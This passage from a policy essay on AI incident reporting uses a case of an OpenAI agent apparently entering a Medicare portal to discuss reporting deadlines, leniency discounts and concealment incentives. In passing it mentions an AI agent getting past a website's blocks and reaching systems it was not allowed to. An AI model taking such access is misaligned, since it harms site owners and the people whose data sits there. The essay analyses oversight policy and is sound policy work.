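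OpenAI recorded the incident about 55 days after the access and emailed the agency 29 days later, 84 days after the access. It said that it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

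If a 72-hour reporting deadline had started with the access in June, it would have expired long before OpenAI recorded the incident. Under such a rule, a company that later reviewed its old records would mostly find breaches it was too late to report. If the deadline starts at discovery, a company can postpone it by not looking for breaches. A legislature could start the deadline at discovery and also require companies to review their agents' activity regularly, for example every two weeks.

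The rule could also separate a first notice from a full report. A short warning within 72 hours would let the website's owner close the gap, and the developer could send a verified account a month later. The first notice will sometimes be wrong, so the developer would need protection from penalties for honest mistakes in it. OpenAI's reporting framework, published six days after the email, puts cases that affect third parties on a "Slow Track", although the company intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible, according to Tom's Hardware.

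The government also needs to be ready to receive the notice. A contact point staffed at all hours would have eliminated most of the 36 hours. The incident crossed a border and caused little damage, so a rule limited to deaths, injuries or very large losses would probably not cover it.

A discount would have mattered in a case like this because OpenAI found the incident through its own review. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the discount should shrink as the authorities gather evidence. If the chance of discovery is 10%, a company that comes forward should pay $1 million of a $10 million fine. If investigators are already examining its records and the chance is 60%, it should pay $6 million, so a developer would have a reason to report early.

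Bad publicity can cancel out the penalty discount for reporting. If reporting costs a developer $2 million in lost business and silence costs $1 million in expected penalties, it will stay silent even if the regulator charges nothing for reported incidents. The regulator could keep early reports confidential for a while, but it would still have to warn the people affected. Otherwise, it has to raise the expected penalty for silence, by finding more incidents itself or increasing the penalty for hiding them.

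### Whether a discount lets companies buy forgiveness

The main objection to leniency is that a company could break a rule on purpose, keep the profit and then confess. A poorly designed scheme would allow this. Suppose skipping a safety test saves a developer $2 million, and the fine is $10 million with a 30% chance of discovery. The expected penalty of $3 million exceeds the saving, so it deters the developer. But if the regulator waives the fine for anyone who reports a violation, the developer can skip the test, report the violation and keep the $2 million.

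A developer that reports itself and pays the $3 million fine loses as much as it expected to lose by staying silent, so it gains nothing from breaking the rule. But to set this fine, the regulator has to estimate the chance of discovery. If it overestimates the chance at 50% and charges $5 million, developers stay silent. If it underestimates the chance at 10% and charges $1 million, they report, but the shortcut becomes profitable.

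The US environmental policy has several protections against this. The agency can still collect any money the company saved by breaking the rule. In the example, taking back the $2 million would remove the gain even if the regulator waived everything else. The policy also excludes repeated violations and those that caused serious harm, and it requires a company to come forward before the government or a lawsuit would have revealed the problem. AI regulators could adopt similar conditions and exclude deliberate breaches, though proving that a developer skipped a test on purpose may require access to its internal messages.

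A discount for reporting is worth little when the original penalty is small. Under a state law with a maximum penalty of $1 million and a 20% chance of discovery, reporting saves a developer at most $800,000, and only compared with being caught. Higher penalties for concealment would make the discount more valuable without raising the cost of an honest report.

If a developer reports that its agent got past a website's blocks and the regulator responds by imposing a stricter standard on that developer alone, other developers will be less willing to report. When an incident reveals a danger that other models are likely to share, the regulator can instead apply the new standard to all of them.
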